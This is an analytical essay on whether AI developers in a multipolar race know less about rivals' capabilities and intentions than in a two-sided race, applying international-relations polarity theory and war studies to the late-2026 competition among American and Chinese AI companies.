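# Information about intentions and capabilities in AI races with two rivals and with many

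## What it means to say an AI race has two sides or many

An AI race is a competition among organisations to be the first to build the most capable artificial intelligence. Each has to choose how fast to go, and the sensible choice depends on how close behind the others are and whether they would slow down too. Usually nobody can be sure of either. Does a developer with many rivals know less about what they can do and intend than a developer with only one?

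Scholars of international relations have argued over a version of this question, about great powers rather than AI developers, since the 1960s. Kenneth Waltz held that miscalculation grows with the number of great powers, and others concluded the opposite. Nobody seems to have directly measured how the number of AI developers affects what they know about each other, so an answer has to draw on theory, the record of past rivalries, formal models of races, and what companies can find out about one another.

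The answer matters to anyone deciding whether to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading American developer, called on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He said that companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, which would otherwise pull ahead. How much they can slow down therefore depends on an estimate of the Chinese projects' capabilities. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington gave no clear answer when asked how large a lead would be enough. Qian thinks the trouble is more psychological than technical. Chinese models trail by months on general benchmarks, but people still ask whether China has some secret advantage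 that the benchmarks miss.

Inspection and trust both require identifying the relevant developers. An inspector has to know which developers are worth inspecting, and a company that promises to hold back if its rivals do has to decide which developers count as rivals.

### What a developer may not know

*Polarity* is the number of actors strong enough to shape a system. A bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. The actors in an AI race are developers, meaning any organisation that builds the most advanced AI, whether a company or a state project. A company that runs many AI agents is still one developer. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein address a separate problem, in which the actors are the AI systems themselves. They use "unipolar" for a future in which one superintelligent system holds power and "multipolar" for one in which several share it.

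A developer's *capability* is what it can do now or soon, including with models it has not released. Its *intention* is what it plans to do with that capability, such as racing, slowing down, or keeping or breaking a promise. The two are hard to separate in practice. The Future of Life Institute, in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold, and that some had made a pause conditional on what competitors do. A developer with a conditional pledge will act on its beliefs about other developers' capabilities, so outsiders must also estimate those beliefs to predict what it will do.

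*Private information* is what an actor knows about itself but its rivals do not, such as the test scores of an unreleased model or how long management would tolerate losing customers during a pause. Rivals are also unsure about things the actor itself does not know. Before a large training run, for example, the developer may not know how good the resulting model will be, in which case an inspector could not find out either.

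An AI race involves at least four kinds of uncertainty, and it helps to separate them because the number of rivals affects each one differently.

One kind of uncertainty concerns a named rival, such as what Google can do with the models it has not released and whether it would keep a promise to wait. Adding a third competitor, or a tenth, does not obviously make Google harder to assess, though it may leave everyone less time to watch Google.

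Uncertainty about the strongest rival is different because any of the rivals could turn out to be the strongest. Suppose, for illustration, that each rival independently has a 10 per cent chance of secretly being ahead. The chance that at least one is ahead is then 10 per cent with one rival and about 61 per cent (1 − 0.9⁹) with nine, even though the developer knows as much about each of them as before. Real developers use similar methods and chips, so their chances are not independent and the true increase is probably smaller.

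Two rivals are on opposite sides, but when there are more actors, each also has to find out who sides with whom. Three actors can split into two camps in three ways, and *n* actors in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways, or 511 for ten actors. The formula overstates the uncertainty, because nearly all of those splits would be absurd in practice, and nationality alone rules out most of them.

Uncertainty about who will win a race is separate from uncertainty about the rivals' intentions and capabilities. Two developers who know they are equally strong cannot predict which of them will win, while a developer far ahead of nine weak, secretive rivals can predict the result fairly well. Evidence that extra rivals make the outcome harder to predict is therefore not enough to show that they make each other's intentions and capabilities harder to judge. In AI, it is also unclear what would count as winning. International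 Business Times observed in *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* (October 2026) that none of the four companies in the title had defined it. President Trump still predicted "a winner and a loser" and probably no second place, according to IANS in *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

### The race in late 2026

American companies are at the front, but their order is not stable. On 17 November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind at 60 points. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of the index on 27 October, an older Claude model led with 58 points and Google looked like a distant third, with 50 for its best entry. Within three weeks Google had a model that scored higher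 than that Claude model.

The Chinese developers follow some months behind, mostly with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of the lag vary with who measures it and what they measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, as of 3 December, a publicly available closed model had first reached the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, ranging from four to 14. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind. In late November Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported an estimate of as much as nine months. The article cited tighter American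 rules on renting out chips and new defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

The spread between three months and nine matters for a decision Anthropic has already made. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. He called the delay very substantial because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of the lead that Raschka measured and about a fifth of Epoch AI's average.

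All these estimates rest on models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The estimates also depend on the choice of tests. When Artificial Analysis revised its index in October, the gap it measured between the best closed and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12.

Two governments also take part, each negotiating for its country. In September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. According to IANS, the other signatories were leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The White House has also taken steps with China towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in the November essay. It is less clear how far either government can vouch for its companies, and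 this affects how much a rival learns from that government's statements.

So the number of sides depends on the unit. A diplomat who counts countries gets two. Someone who counts companies gets roughly ten, with a good deal of room for argument at the edges. The Future of Life Institute graded nine leading companies in July 2026:

- from the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI
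- from China, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai
- from Europe, the French company Mistral

The list omits Moonshot, although Tom's Hardware names Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the leading Chinese model. Adding Moonshot brings the list to ten, and adding Amazon, whose Ergo is the best American open-weight model according to Raschka, would bring it to eleven.

The number of rivals in a race depends on the cut-off as much as on the unit counted. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), published by the Chinese news site IT之家 at the end of November, gives the weekly rankings of Arena, a platform where users compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The top ten places for general use went to three developers (Google, Meta and Anthropic), and the top ten for building web pages went to four (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba). Extending the count to the first thirty brings it to at least ten, adding Moonshot,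 DeepSeek, Tencent, Xiaomi, Thinking Machines and the maker of Grok, listed as SpaceXAI. Arena's votes record what users like, which is not quite the same as what a model can do, but the choice of cut-off affects the count in any ranking.

The definition of polarity helps with this choice because it counts only actors strong enough to shape the system. A Chinese developer several months behind shapes the system if American companies refuse to slow down by more than their lead. A developer several years behind would not, however good its models were for ordinary customers. By this standard, China has more than one actor. When CAISI evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models that were among China's best. An American who asks what "China" can do is therefore asking what the best of several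 companies can do. This is the second kind of uncertainty, though people often mistake it for the first.

### Power and camps

Counting the actors in a race doesn't show how they are aligned. Ten companies that all distrust each other are in a different kind of race from ten companies split into two hostile groups. The political scientist Frank Wayman drew this distinction for states in *Bipolarity and War* (1984). He argued that scholars had used "bipolar" for two separate conditions, and that a system could be bipolar in one respect and multipolar in the other.

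Wayman distinguishes polarity based on the distribution of power from polarity based on friendship and enmity. A system is *power bipolar* when two hostile powers are so much stronger than everyone else that they can defend themselves without allies, and *power multipolar* when capabilities are more even and hostility is still high. A system is *cluster bipolar* when most or all of its members belong to two tight, mutually hostile camps, with few or none in between. In the perfect case, every member is closer to all its partners than to anyone in the other camp. In a *cluster multipolar* system, members are scattered more evenly, with intermediaries and with loyalties that cut across the main quarrel.

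Europe, in Wayman's account, went through all four combinations in about half a century, with the United States as one of the actors:

| | Two camps | Many alignments |
|---|---|---|
| **Power in several hands** | Second World War | Between the wars, before Hitler's rise |
| **Power in two hands** | Cold War, early 1950s | Early 1970s |

In the Second World War, almost every important state belonged to one of two clear camps, the fascist or the anti-fascist coalition. Yet Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union needed each other's support, and none of them dominated as the two superpowers later did. By the early 1970s, the two superpowers were still far more powerful than any other state, but the blocs around them had loosened, most visibly in their trade.

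The AI race of late 2026 most closely resembles the wartime combination, at least in outline. Several companies hold power, and most of them are divided politically into an American and a Chinese bloc. Amodei's plan for slowing down follows the same division. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, while their governments would seek terms with authoritarian states, the hard part being verification. Under the White House accord, which no Chinese company signed, American developers meet regularly to work out safety standards.

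But the camps are looser than the wartime ones. Mistral is neither American nor Chinese. *La IA china acorta distancias* (El Financiero, 2026) reports that American businesses such as Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese models on local servers. It also describes Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as backing some form of slowdown, while neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing. On that issue the division is between companies and governments rather than between the two countries. This fits the pattern Wayman described, in which an opponent on one question becomes an ally on another.

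The analogy also fails because the wartime allies depended on one another, whereas American AI companies compete for the same customers. Anthropic's closest rivals in capability are OpenAI and Google, which are in its own camp and signed the same accord. Washington worries most about the intentions of Chinese companies that are some months behind. A developer in Anthropic's position can be fairly sure who sides with whom and still have no idea which of its nine or ten competitors will be strongest next spring.

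## Why more rivals might be harder to read, and why they might not

The idea that many rivals are harder to judge than two comes mainly from Kenneth Waltz, who argued for it in a 1964 article and a 1979 book and still held it in 2000. Waltz's theory, neorealism, explains much of what states do by the situation they are in, and largely sets aside their leaders and ideologies. States have no government above them, so each has to look after its own safety. The number of great powers, however, changes from one era to another. Waltz compared this approach to predicting how firms will behave in different kinds of market without looking inside each firm, so it may seem natural to apply his argument to companies.

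### Waltz's premises

In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz gave two reasons why competition among several powers is more complicated than competition between two. Uncertainty about relative capabilities increases with the number of states, and it is hard to estimate how strong a coalition is or whether it will hold together. Waltz had already argued in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988) that with several great powers, it is unclear who threatens whom and who will deal with a threat.

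He explained the premise about capabilities least. It could mean only that an actor with more rivals has more estimates to make, which is clearly true. It could also mean that each estimate becomes less accurate, which is a much stronger claim and needs its own argument.

Waltz also argued that in a world of, say, five great powers, a state can lose a partner or fail to win one, so it has to shape its plans to suit both the allies it has and the ones it wants. Before the First World War, the partners on each side were about equally strong and needed each other. Germany had to follow if Austria-Hungary marched, and Russia had to follow if France did. Anyone trying to predict what Germany would do therefore had to predict what Austria-Hungary would do too. Waltz contrasted this with 1956, when Britain and France tried to seize the Suez Canal. The United States did not depend on them for its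 own security, so it could oppose them and put heavy financial pressure on one of them. An analyst in Moscow could have predicted American policy that year without first predicting British policy.

In a bipolar world, Waltz wrote, "who is a danger to whom is never in doubt". In 1938, when there were several great powers, Neville Chamberlain could describe the quarrel over Czechoslovakia as one among distant people of whom the British knew nothing. Harry Truman could not say the same about the Korean War in 1950, because anything that affected one superpower mattered to the other. The Americans had to know about Korea "or quickly find out". With several powers, a leader with designs on a neighbour can also hope that the others won't unite in time, as Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor in 1914, and Hitler both did.

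Waltz thought that two powers would tend to overreact, since each treats the other's gain as its own loss, and that several powers would tend to miscalculate. He considered miscalculation worse because it can end in a general war, whereas overreaction at worst wastes money on arms and perhaps leads to limited wars. This ranking doesn't carry over well to AI, because one of the main things people fear from an AI race is a form of overreaction, in which a competitor develops the technology faster than necessary in response to a lead that its rival doesn't have.

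### Mearsheimer on resolve

John Mearsheimer, another realist, gave the most detailed version of the argument about miscalculation. In *Back to the Future*, Mearsheimer (1990) predicted that Europe would become more prone to war if the Cold War ended and the superpowers withdrew. He thought a bipolar system was more peaceful for three reasons, of which only the last concerns information: it has fewer pairs of states that might fight, its imbalances of power are fewer and easier to correct, and its members make fewer mistakes about each other.

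Mearsheimer had two kinds of mistake in mind. First, a state may underestimate an opponent's resolve and push it too far. He thought this more likely among many powers because alignments keep shifting. By the time a state has learned what an adversary will tolerate, the two may have become friends, and it may have to start again with a new adversary. Second, a state may misjudge the coalition it faces, either by missing some of the states that will oppose it or by counting on allies who stay out of the fight. When there are only two powers, each has one main enemy, so neither can make the second mistake, and over time they learn each other's limits. He concluded that this simplicity makes states more certain about each other, which helps keep the peace.

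The point about resolve is about intentions, and it seems to me the most useful thing he adds for

 anyone thinking about AI developers. But it depends on how long a relationship has lasted at least as much as on how many there are. By Mearsheimer's own account, Europe went through a handful of major crises between 1945 and 1963 and no East-West crisis after that. If the superpowers were learning each other's limits, the lessons took about 18 years. Two rivals who met last year would have no such understanding, and three who had competed steadily for decades might. Mearsheimer allowed for something like this when he noted that Europe's powers came to share basic rules of diplomacy in the eighteenth century, though there were several of them.

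He acknowledged in 1990 that he knew of no conclusive study and that his case rested chiefly on deduction. Europe had been multipolar from the start of its state system until 1945, so its history offered little to compare. Athens and Sparta looked like an earlier bipolar pair, and they went to war, but he thought the ancient record was too sketchy to settle anything. Wayman instead treats that war as an example of power multipolarity, because both cities relied on elaborate coalitions.

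The Cold War is also an awkward test because its two main rivals had nuclear weapons. Mearsheimer credited its peace to those weapons and to the rough equality of the superpowers as well as to bipolarity, and could not say precisely how much each contributed. He also remarked that wars of miscalculation are less likely when the available weapons make relative power easier to estimate. Some of the clarity that he and Waltz attributed to having two powers may therefore have come from nuclear weapons.

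### Pairs, camps and attention

How much harder the job gets with more actors depends on what one counts.

| Actors | Pairs | Ways to split into two camps | Attention for each rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 15 | 31 | 20% |

The number of pairs is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, because each of *n* actors faces *n* − 1 others and multiplying the two counts every pair twice. For the camps, each actor joins one of two sides, which gives 2ⁿ combinations. Swapping the camps' names changes nothing, so only half of these are distinct. Excluding the case in which everyone is on the same side leaves 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1, the formula behind the earlier example with ten actors. The last column assumes that an actor divides a fixed amount of attention equally among its rivals, so each gets 1/(*n* − 1) of it.

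An actor has to estimate *n* − 1 capabilities, one for each rival, so the number rises from one to five as the system grows from two actors to six. The number of pairs matters if the actor also needs to know how its rivals get on with each other, and the number of camps matters if it expects them to take sides and act together. When Waltz wrote that uncertainties multiply, he could have meant a fivefold increase or a 31-fold one.

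Coalitions add so much uncertainty because they can change the balance of power even when everyone's individual strength is public. Suppose six powers are equally strong and all of them know it. Any one of them could still end up alone against five, or with four partners against one, so its side might hold anything from a sixth to five sixths of the total. Errors about individual strength are small compared with that range, and some of them cancel out, so a coalition's strength is easier to estimate than its membership. If an analyst's estimate for each of five equal rivals is typically off by 10 per cent, and the errors are independent, the estimate of their combined strength is typically off by only about 4.5 per cent (10/√5).

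### The case that divided attention is good

Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer had published the opposite conclusion about war a few months before Waltz's first article appeared. Their paper, *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), offered reasons why wars might become rarer and less intense as a system moves away from bipolarity, an idea they called widely accepted.

Part of their explanation was that more actors means more kinds of relationship. When there are only two camps, every dispute sets the same people against each other, and each side comes to see the other as the enemy. With more actors, some have ties to both sides of a dispute, so hostility is less likely to become entrenched.

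The rest of the argument concerned attention. As the number of independent actors grows, a country can give each of them a smaller share of its attention. If it must give a rival some minimum share before it starts behaving in ways that lead to armed conflict, then with enough rivals the average share falls below that minimum and the behavior never starts.

Much depends on how high that minimum is. If attention divides equally and the minimum is 30 per cent, five actors are enough to bring every rival below it, since each actor then has four rivals and gives each one 25 per cent. If the minimum is 10 per cent, it takes twelve actors. The ten or so leading AI developers would each give a rival about 11 per cent, which is below the first minimum but just above the second. It's hard to see how anyone would measure the minimum for a government, let alone a company.

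The argument also depends on the threshold more than it first appears to. Deutsch and Singer were thinking of arms races of the kind that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, had modelled. In a simple version, each side raises its spending in proportion to the other's arms, with a strength *k*, while the burden of its own arms holds it back with a strength *a*. Between two identical rivals, spending runs away when *k* is greater than *a*. If there are six identical rivals and each divides its reaction equally, it responds to each of the other five with strength *k*/5. When one rival arms alone, each of the others responds a fifth as strongly as a single rival would have, which is the calming effect. But when all six arm together, each responds to five rivals with strength *k*/5, which adds up to *k*, so spending still runs away when *k* is greater than *a*.

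Dividing attention among many rivals can calm a conflict between two of them, but it does nothing about a race that all of them have joined unless small responses drop to zero. The AI race looks more like the second case. Deutsch and Singer thought that even multipolar systems eventually destroy themselves, though tight bipolar ones seemed to them much less stable. They hoped that a gradual move to more powers might allow time to find a better basis for order.

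Waltz accepted that governments pay less attention to each rival as the number of rivals grows, but he argued, as Wayman reports it, that divided attention breeds miscalculation and so makes war more likely. The two sides could both be right, because attention feeds hostility and also supplies information. They disagree about what governments do when they haven't been watching closely. In Deutsch and Singer's account, a government misses a provocation and doesn't respond, while in Waltz's it fails to notice that others will resist and takes a risk it should have avoided.

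A government might also know that it is ignorant about its rivals and assume the worst. Qian described a worry in Washington about a secret Chinese advantage, which is close to this. Having to divide its attention among many rivals would not calm such a government.

The two arguments disagree on other points, but both imply that an actor with many rivals learns less about each one. Both also treat attention as roughly fixed, which it need not be. The worst case is a fixed budget split equally among all rivals, but a government or large company can hire more analysts as it gains rivals, and it can focus on the two or three that worry it most and only glance at the rest.

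### The missile gap

Two rivals who give each other their full attention may still badly misjudge each other. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Satellite photographs soon undermined the belief, and by September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviets had no more than about 25 launchers. The United States was ahead.

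Washington knew the Soviet Union was its rival and cared a great deal about how capable it was, but lacked a way to see into a closed country. Satellite photographs solved much of that problem, while the number of great powers stayed the same. This is strong evidence that having only one rival isn't enough to make its capability clear, though a single case can't show that a third superpower would have made the estimates no worse.

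Waltz could have replied that an exaggerated fear of Soviet missiles was the kind of overreaction he expected from two powers, and that avoiding a major war, the outcome he cared about, did not depend on counting missiles accurately. This reply defends his theory of war but does less to support the premise about capabilities, since the Americans had only one important number to estimate and were wrong about which side was ahead.

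Waltz himself observed that the superpowers had very little to do with each other economically, and he approved because it left them with less to quarrel about. The lack of trade must also have left Americans with fewer ordinary ways to learn about Soviet industry, such as through suppliers, customers and visiting engineers. If so, what a power can know about its rival depends on contact between them, and two rivals can have less contact with each other than many rivals do.

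### More watchers

The table's attention column omits the total attention each actor receives, which doesn't depend on the number of actors. With six actors, for example, each gives a particular rival only a fifth of its attention, but five actors are watching that rival. Whether anyone is worse informed with more rivals depends on how much the watchers learn from each other.

Suppose the typical error in an estimate shrinks with the square root of the effort behind it, as it does when analysts average independent observations. An actor working alone with a fifth of the attention then makes errors about 2.2 times as large (√5). If all five watchers pool independent findings, the error falls back to that of a single rival giving its full attention. Pooling doesn't help when every watcher lacks the same information. For example, five allied intelligence services without satellites could all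 have made the same mistake about Soviet missiles.

Rivals don't usually pool their findings on purpose, but they publish some, leak others and lose staff who remember things, and every extra actor adds people who might talk. When a model is tested publicly, as Artificial Analysis does, all of its maker's competitors can learn from the results at once. On the other hand, Mearsheimer points out that members of an alliance try to pass its burdens to one another, and watching a common rival is one such burden. If anyone's discovery will soon be everyone's, each actor has a reason to let somebody else do the watching. The six might therefore do less watching between them than was assumed in the arithmetic.

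Third parties can carry information as well as collect it. Wayman describes how states between two hostile camps offer neutral meeting places and propose terms that neither side would accept from its enemy. In 1968, for example, the United States and North Vietnam agreed to meet in Paris. A mediator who talks to both sides also learns what each might settle for. Satellites cannot supply this information about intentions, so two powers with no one between them have to do without it.

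But more sources of information don't help an actor much if it can't tell which are honest, and some third parties would rather the others stayed confused. Mearsheimer notes that a state with two potential adversaries may stand aside, hoping they will exhaust each other. Such a state has little reason to correct their mistakes. Wayman adds that a threatened party may stir up a separate quarrel to split the coalition against it.

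Extra rivals also give an observer something to compare. Suppose a company's only competitor releases nothing for three months. A training run may have failed, or a very strong model may be on its way. With five competitors, the company has some idea of how long such silences normally last and what tends to follow them. The comparison works best when the rivals use similar methods and hardware, because what the company learns about one is also a clue about the rest. It works badly for a secretive rival that does things differently, which may be the one the company most needs to understand.

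### When coalitions matter

Uncertainty about coalitions produces the largest numbers in the table, but it affects a developer's estimate of capabilities only if its rivals can combine. An extra ally adds to a military coalition's strength almost at once because armies can fight side by side, but good relations between AI companies don't by themselves produce a better model. The companies would have to share chips, research or staff, either by choice or because a government forced them to. Where partnerships don't involve such sharing, a developer can ignore most of the 31 ways six actors might divide.

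There is also less doubt about who threatens whom. In a race to be first, every developer near the front competes with every other, whatever their politics. Waltz's worry about who will deal with a threat applies better to AI races. If a little-known laboratory made a surprising advance, each of ten larger companies might assume that another was looking into it, whereas a company with a single rival would be slower to assume that someone else was dealing with it.

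Coalitions matter more for intentions, because a joint slowdown is itself a coalition. Its members need only hold back together, without combining their capabilities, and one strong defector may be enough to ruin the arrangement. Waltz described a similar predicament among allies of equal strength, where each depends on the others and none can control them. Suppose a developer will pause only if all its rivals do, and each rival has an independent 90 per cent chance of keeping its word. The chance that the pause holds falls from 90 per cent with one rival to about 59 per cent (0.9⁵) with five, even though the developer trusts each rival just as much.

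## What the history of great-power conflict shows

Political scientists have mostly tested these arguments by counting wars. In these arguments, having more powers leaves leaders less sure about each other, and this uncertainty leads them to start more wars or fewer, depending on the theory. Counting wars tests both steps at once. If wars are equally common with two powers and with six, leaders may have been equally well informed in both cases, or they may have been worse informed with six and more careful.

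### Wars among few powers and many

Wayman tested his distinction between concentrated power and tight camps on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, which numbered between four and eight at any time. He measured both about every five years and compared the results with the amount of war over the next five years. He counted war in nation-months, so two countries at war for six months add up to 12.

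He called power bipolar when the two strongest states held more than half of the major powers' combined capabilities. Power was less concentrated 34 per cent of the time, so about 34 per cent of the wars should have begun in those years if concentration made no difference. Only 27 per cent did. But three quarters of the wars that began in those years were large, including both world wars, while three quarters of those that began in the bipolar years were small. The pattern weakens with other cut-offs but doesn't disappear.

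Wayman's result is some evidence against the idea that having many powers leads to misjudgement, since more misjudgement should have started more wars. The size of the wars can be explained without misjudgement, because a power that needs its allies has to fight when they do. But a leader who miscounts the opposing coalition could also end up in a much bigger war than planned, so the result doesn't rule out Mearsheimer's worry about coalitions.

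Wayman counted powers as a bloc if each had a defence pact with all the others. To measure how tight the camps were, he added the number of blocs to the number of unattached powers and divided by the total number of powers. Five powers with three in one bloc score 3/5, or 0.6 (one bloc plus two unattached powers), and lower scores mean tighter camps. In the twentieth century, war declined when alignments loosened (a correlation of −0.56, which accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation). In the nineteenth century, alliances tended to loosen before wars. Wayman guessed, but could not test, that rising hostility led to war and also led states to leave their blocs and keep their options open. If he is right, nineteenth-century alignments became hardest to read when war was approaching.

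Other studies disagree about whether the number of powers matters at all. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman (1988), in *Empirical Support for Systemic and Dyadic Explanations of International Conflict*, examined European crises from 1816 to 1965. They found no sign that the distribution of power, the number of poles or their tightness affected the risk of war, and had more success with explanations based on individual leaders' incentives. Wars between major powers began in only six of the 140 years for which they had full data. They couldn't estimate one of their models on those years because it had more explanatory variables than there were wars. Six cases are too few to rule out a fairly large effect.

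*The Magnitude of Warfare Revisited* (Nilsson, 2021) used five measures of polarity to study how long wars lasted between 1816 and 1992. It found initial support for the idea that wars last longer when there are more poles, perhaps because the two sides took longer to discover each other's strength, or because more states were available to join in.

### The shortage of bipolar periods

Wayman's cut-off makes power bipolar for about two thirds of the period he studied. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman point out that, by Waltz's stricter definition, the only bipolar period since the Napoleonic Wars is the one that began in 1945. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023) also counts the eighteenth-century rivalry between Britain and France as bipolar, but still finds surprisingly few systems that were not multipolar. It gives an example of how widely scholars differ in classifying the same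 facts: one analysis describes 1919 as unipolar, another as multipolar with an even balance, and a third as multipolar with an uneven balance.

Camps are also hard to count. Wayman complained that Bueno de Mesquita had counted clusters of allies among all the states in the world, including a 1960 cluster of Finland and Mongolia. Adding that cluster to the ten others raised the number of possible pairs of clusters from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO would have. The 1950s were one of the four most multipolar decades for alliances by Bueno de Mesquita's count, but the most bipolar decade since Napoleon by Wayman's, which covered only major powers.

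Nuclear weapons already complicated Mearsheimer's account of the Cold War, and the Stimson Center calls them a giant confounding variable. It quotes a 1993 article in which Waltz himself expected them to restore much of bipolarity's simplicity to a world of many powers.

One way to avoid this problem is to compare periods before nuclear weapons existed, as the political scientist Ted Hopf did for European warfare in 1495–1521 and 1521–59. Polarity changed between the two periods, but wars stayed about as frequent, according to *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013). Hopf thought the balance between attack and defence, which had hardly changed, was the better explanation.

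Another way is to compare a prediction with later events. In 1990, Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would become more prone to war. The Stimson Center considers that forecast highly inaccurate, even taking the war in Ukraine into account. The test is not entirely fair to him, since his forecast assumed that both superpowers would leave Europe, and American troops stayed.

### Change and the appetite for risk

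*Systemic Polarization and the Occurrence and Duration of War* (Bueno de Mesquita, 1978) proposed that uncertainty comes from change in the structure of the international system, whatever that structure is. The number of powers may therefore be the wrong thing to look at.

Wayman reports figures from his earlier work on the twentieth century that partly fit this idea. The number of possible pairs among the poles correlated at 0.32 with the amount of war over the next five years, and the increase in that number over the previous five years correlated at 0.52. These correlations account for about 10 and 27 per cent of the variation, respectively. However, both figures rest on the method that gave Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO. The second also measures growth in the number of pairs, but a sudden fall should be just as confusing if change itself is the cause.

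If he is right, an AI race would be hard to assess with any number of entrants, at least while the order of the leading companies can change within three weeks.

Bueno de Mesquita also objected that most writers on polarity had assumed, without saying so, that leaders generally seek risks or generally avoid them. If a government thinks an attack is equally likely to win it a province or lose it one, it will attack if it seeks risks and hold back if it avoids them. If the stakes rise to two provinces either way, the average result is still zero, but the risk-seeking government has more reason to attack and the cautious one has more reason not to. Greater uncertainty could therefore cause or prevent wars, depending on leaders' attitudes to risk.

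Huth, Bennett and Gelpi (1992), in *System Uncertainty, Risk Propensity, and International Conflict among the Great Powers*, tested this on pairs of great-power rivals from 1816 to 1975, to explain when one rival starts a militarized dispute with the other. Such disputes include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Their dataset, *Initiation of Militarized Disputes Among Great Power Rivals, 1816-1975* (Huth, Bennett and Gelpi, 1995), covers nine powers: Britain, France, Russia, Austria-Hungary, Germany, Italy, the United States, Japan and China. They based their measure of leaders' attitudes to risk on prospect theory. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who developed the theory, found that people tend to gamble when they face a loss and avoid risk when they have a gain to protect.

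The results supported their main hypothesis, that the effect of the international system depends on how willing leaders are to take risks. Arms races, shifts in relative power and the rivals' own past and current disputes mattered too. These are facts about a particular pair of states, and a government could follow them however many other powers there were. Huth and colleagues found no systematic effect of nuclear weapons on whether great powers started disputes. This partly answers the objection about nuclear weapons, but the weapons could still have stopped disputes from turning into wars.

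### Doubt about who would win

Bas and Schub (2016), in *How Uncertainty about War Outcomes Affects War Onset*, tried to measure uncertainty directly instead of using polarity, the number of powers, as a stand-in. They consider polarity too imprecise, along with measures that compare only the two states in a quarrel. Their own measure works for a system of any size. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* explains that it covers all the states that might matter to a conflict between two others and gives the more powerful ones more weight. Uncertainty is highest when there are many powerful states of about equal strength, because any of them could join in and change the result.

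A toy calculation, much simpler than the real measure, shows why the strength of third parties matters. An attacker of strength 40 faces a defender of strength 20. Each of four other states must join one side or the other, so there are 16 possible alignments.

| Strength of each third party | Attacker's side at worst | Attacker's side at best | Ways in which the attacker's side is stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
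| 2 | 59% of total strength | 71% | 16 of 16 |
| 20 | 29% | 86% | 11 of 16 |

If the bystanders are weak, the attacker has the stronger side whatever they do, but if they are strong, it may face a much stronger side. We can't tell which is the case from the number of powers alone. For example, if one power has a strength of 60 and five others have 8 each, the strongest still outmatches the other five combined, by 60 to 40.

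Bas and Schub then compared their measure of uncertainty with the onset of militarized disputes, controlling for distance, type of government, existing rivalry, alliances and shared borders. According to Chicago Policy Review, raising system-wide uncertainty from the 10th to the 90th percentile, with everything else held constant, lowered the probability of conflict from 15.6 to 9.7 per cent. In a separate model, the expected number of new conflicts a year fell from around 11 to less than one.

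They repeated the exercise for five regions. For each, they treated the region's states, all major powers and any neighbour of the two states in question as relevant. The yearly number of regional conflicts fell to about a quarter. The probability of conflict also tended to fall, but the effect was not statistically significant in some versions of the model.

The direction of these results is more convincing than their size, because the same change in uncertainty goes with a fall of about 38 per cent in the first and more than 90 per cent in the second. The Chicago Policy Review article also does not specify what the 15.6 per cent probability refers to, which could be, for example, a dispute between one pair of states in one year. The yearly totals are probably the weaker evidence. The global distribution of power changes slowly, so comparing years of high and low uncertainty means comparing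 eras that also differed in many other ways.

Bas and Schub interpret the result as prudence, meaning that states hold back when they can't tell who would win. The result is the best available evidence on the second step in the reasoning, from uncertainty to war, and it goes against Waltz. It is much less informative about the first step, because Bas and Schub argued in their theory that more powers of equal strength produce more uncertainty, and built that into their measure, rather than discovering it. They also measured uncertainty about who would win, not about what each state could do or intended.

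It's also unclear what a prudent developer would do in an AI race. A government can decline to start a war it doubts it would win, but a developer with similar doubts is already in the race, and might respond by slowing down or by hurrying.

### False confidence

In another 2016 article, Bas and Schub studied secret alliances and found that some gaps in knowledge make conflict more likely. Suppose two states are equally strong, but one has a hidden ally of the same strength, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength. The state without an ally thinks its chance is one half, while the other knows that its own chance is two thirds. These add up to more than one, so the two states may not find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub concluded that this kind of mutual optimism is a plausible and significant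 trigger for conflict.

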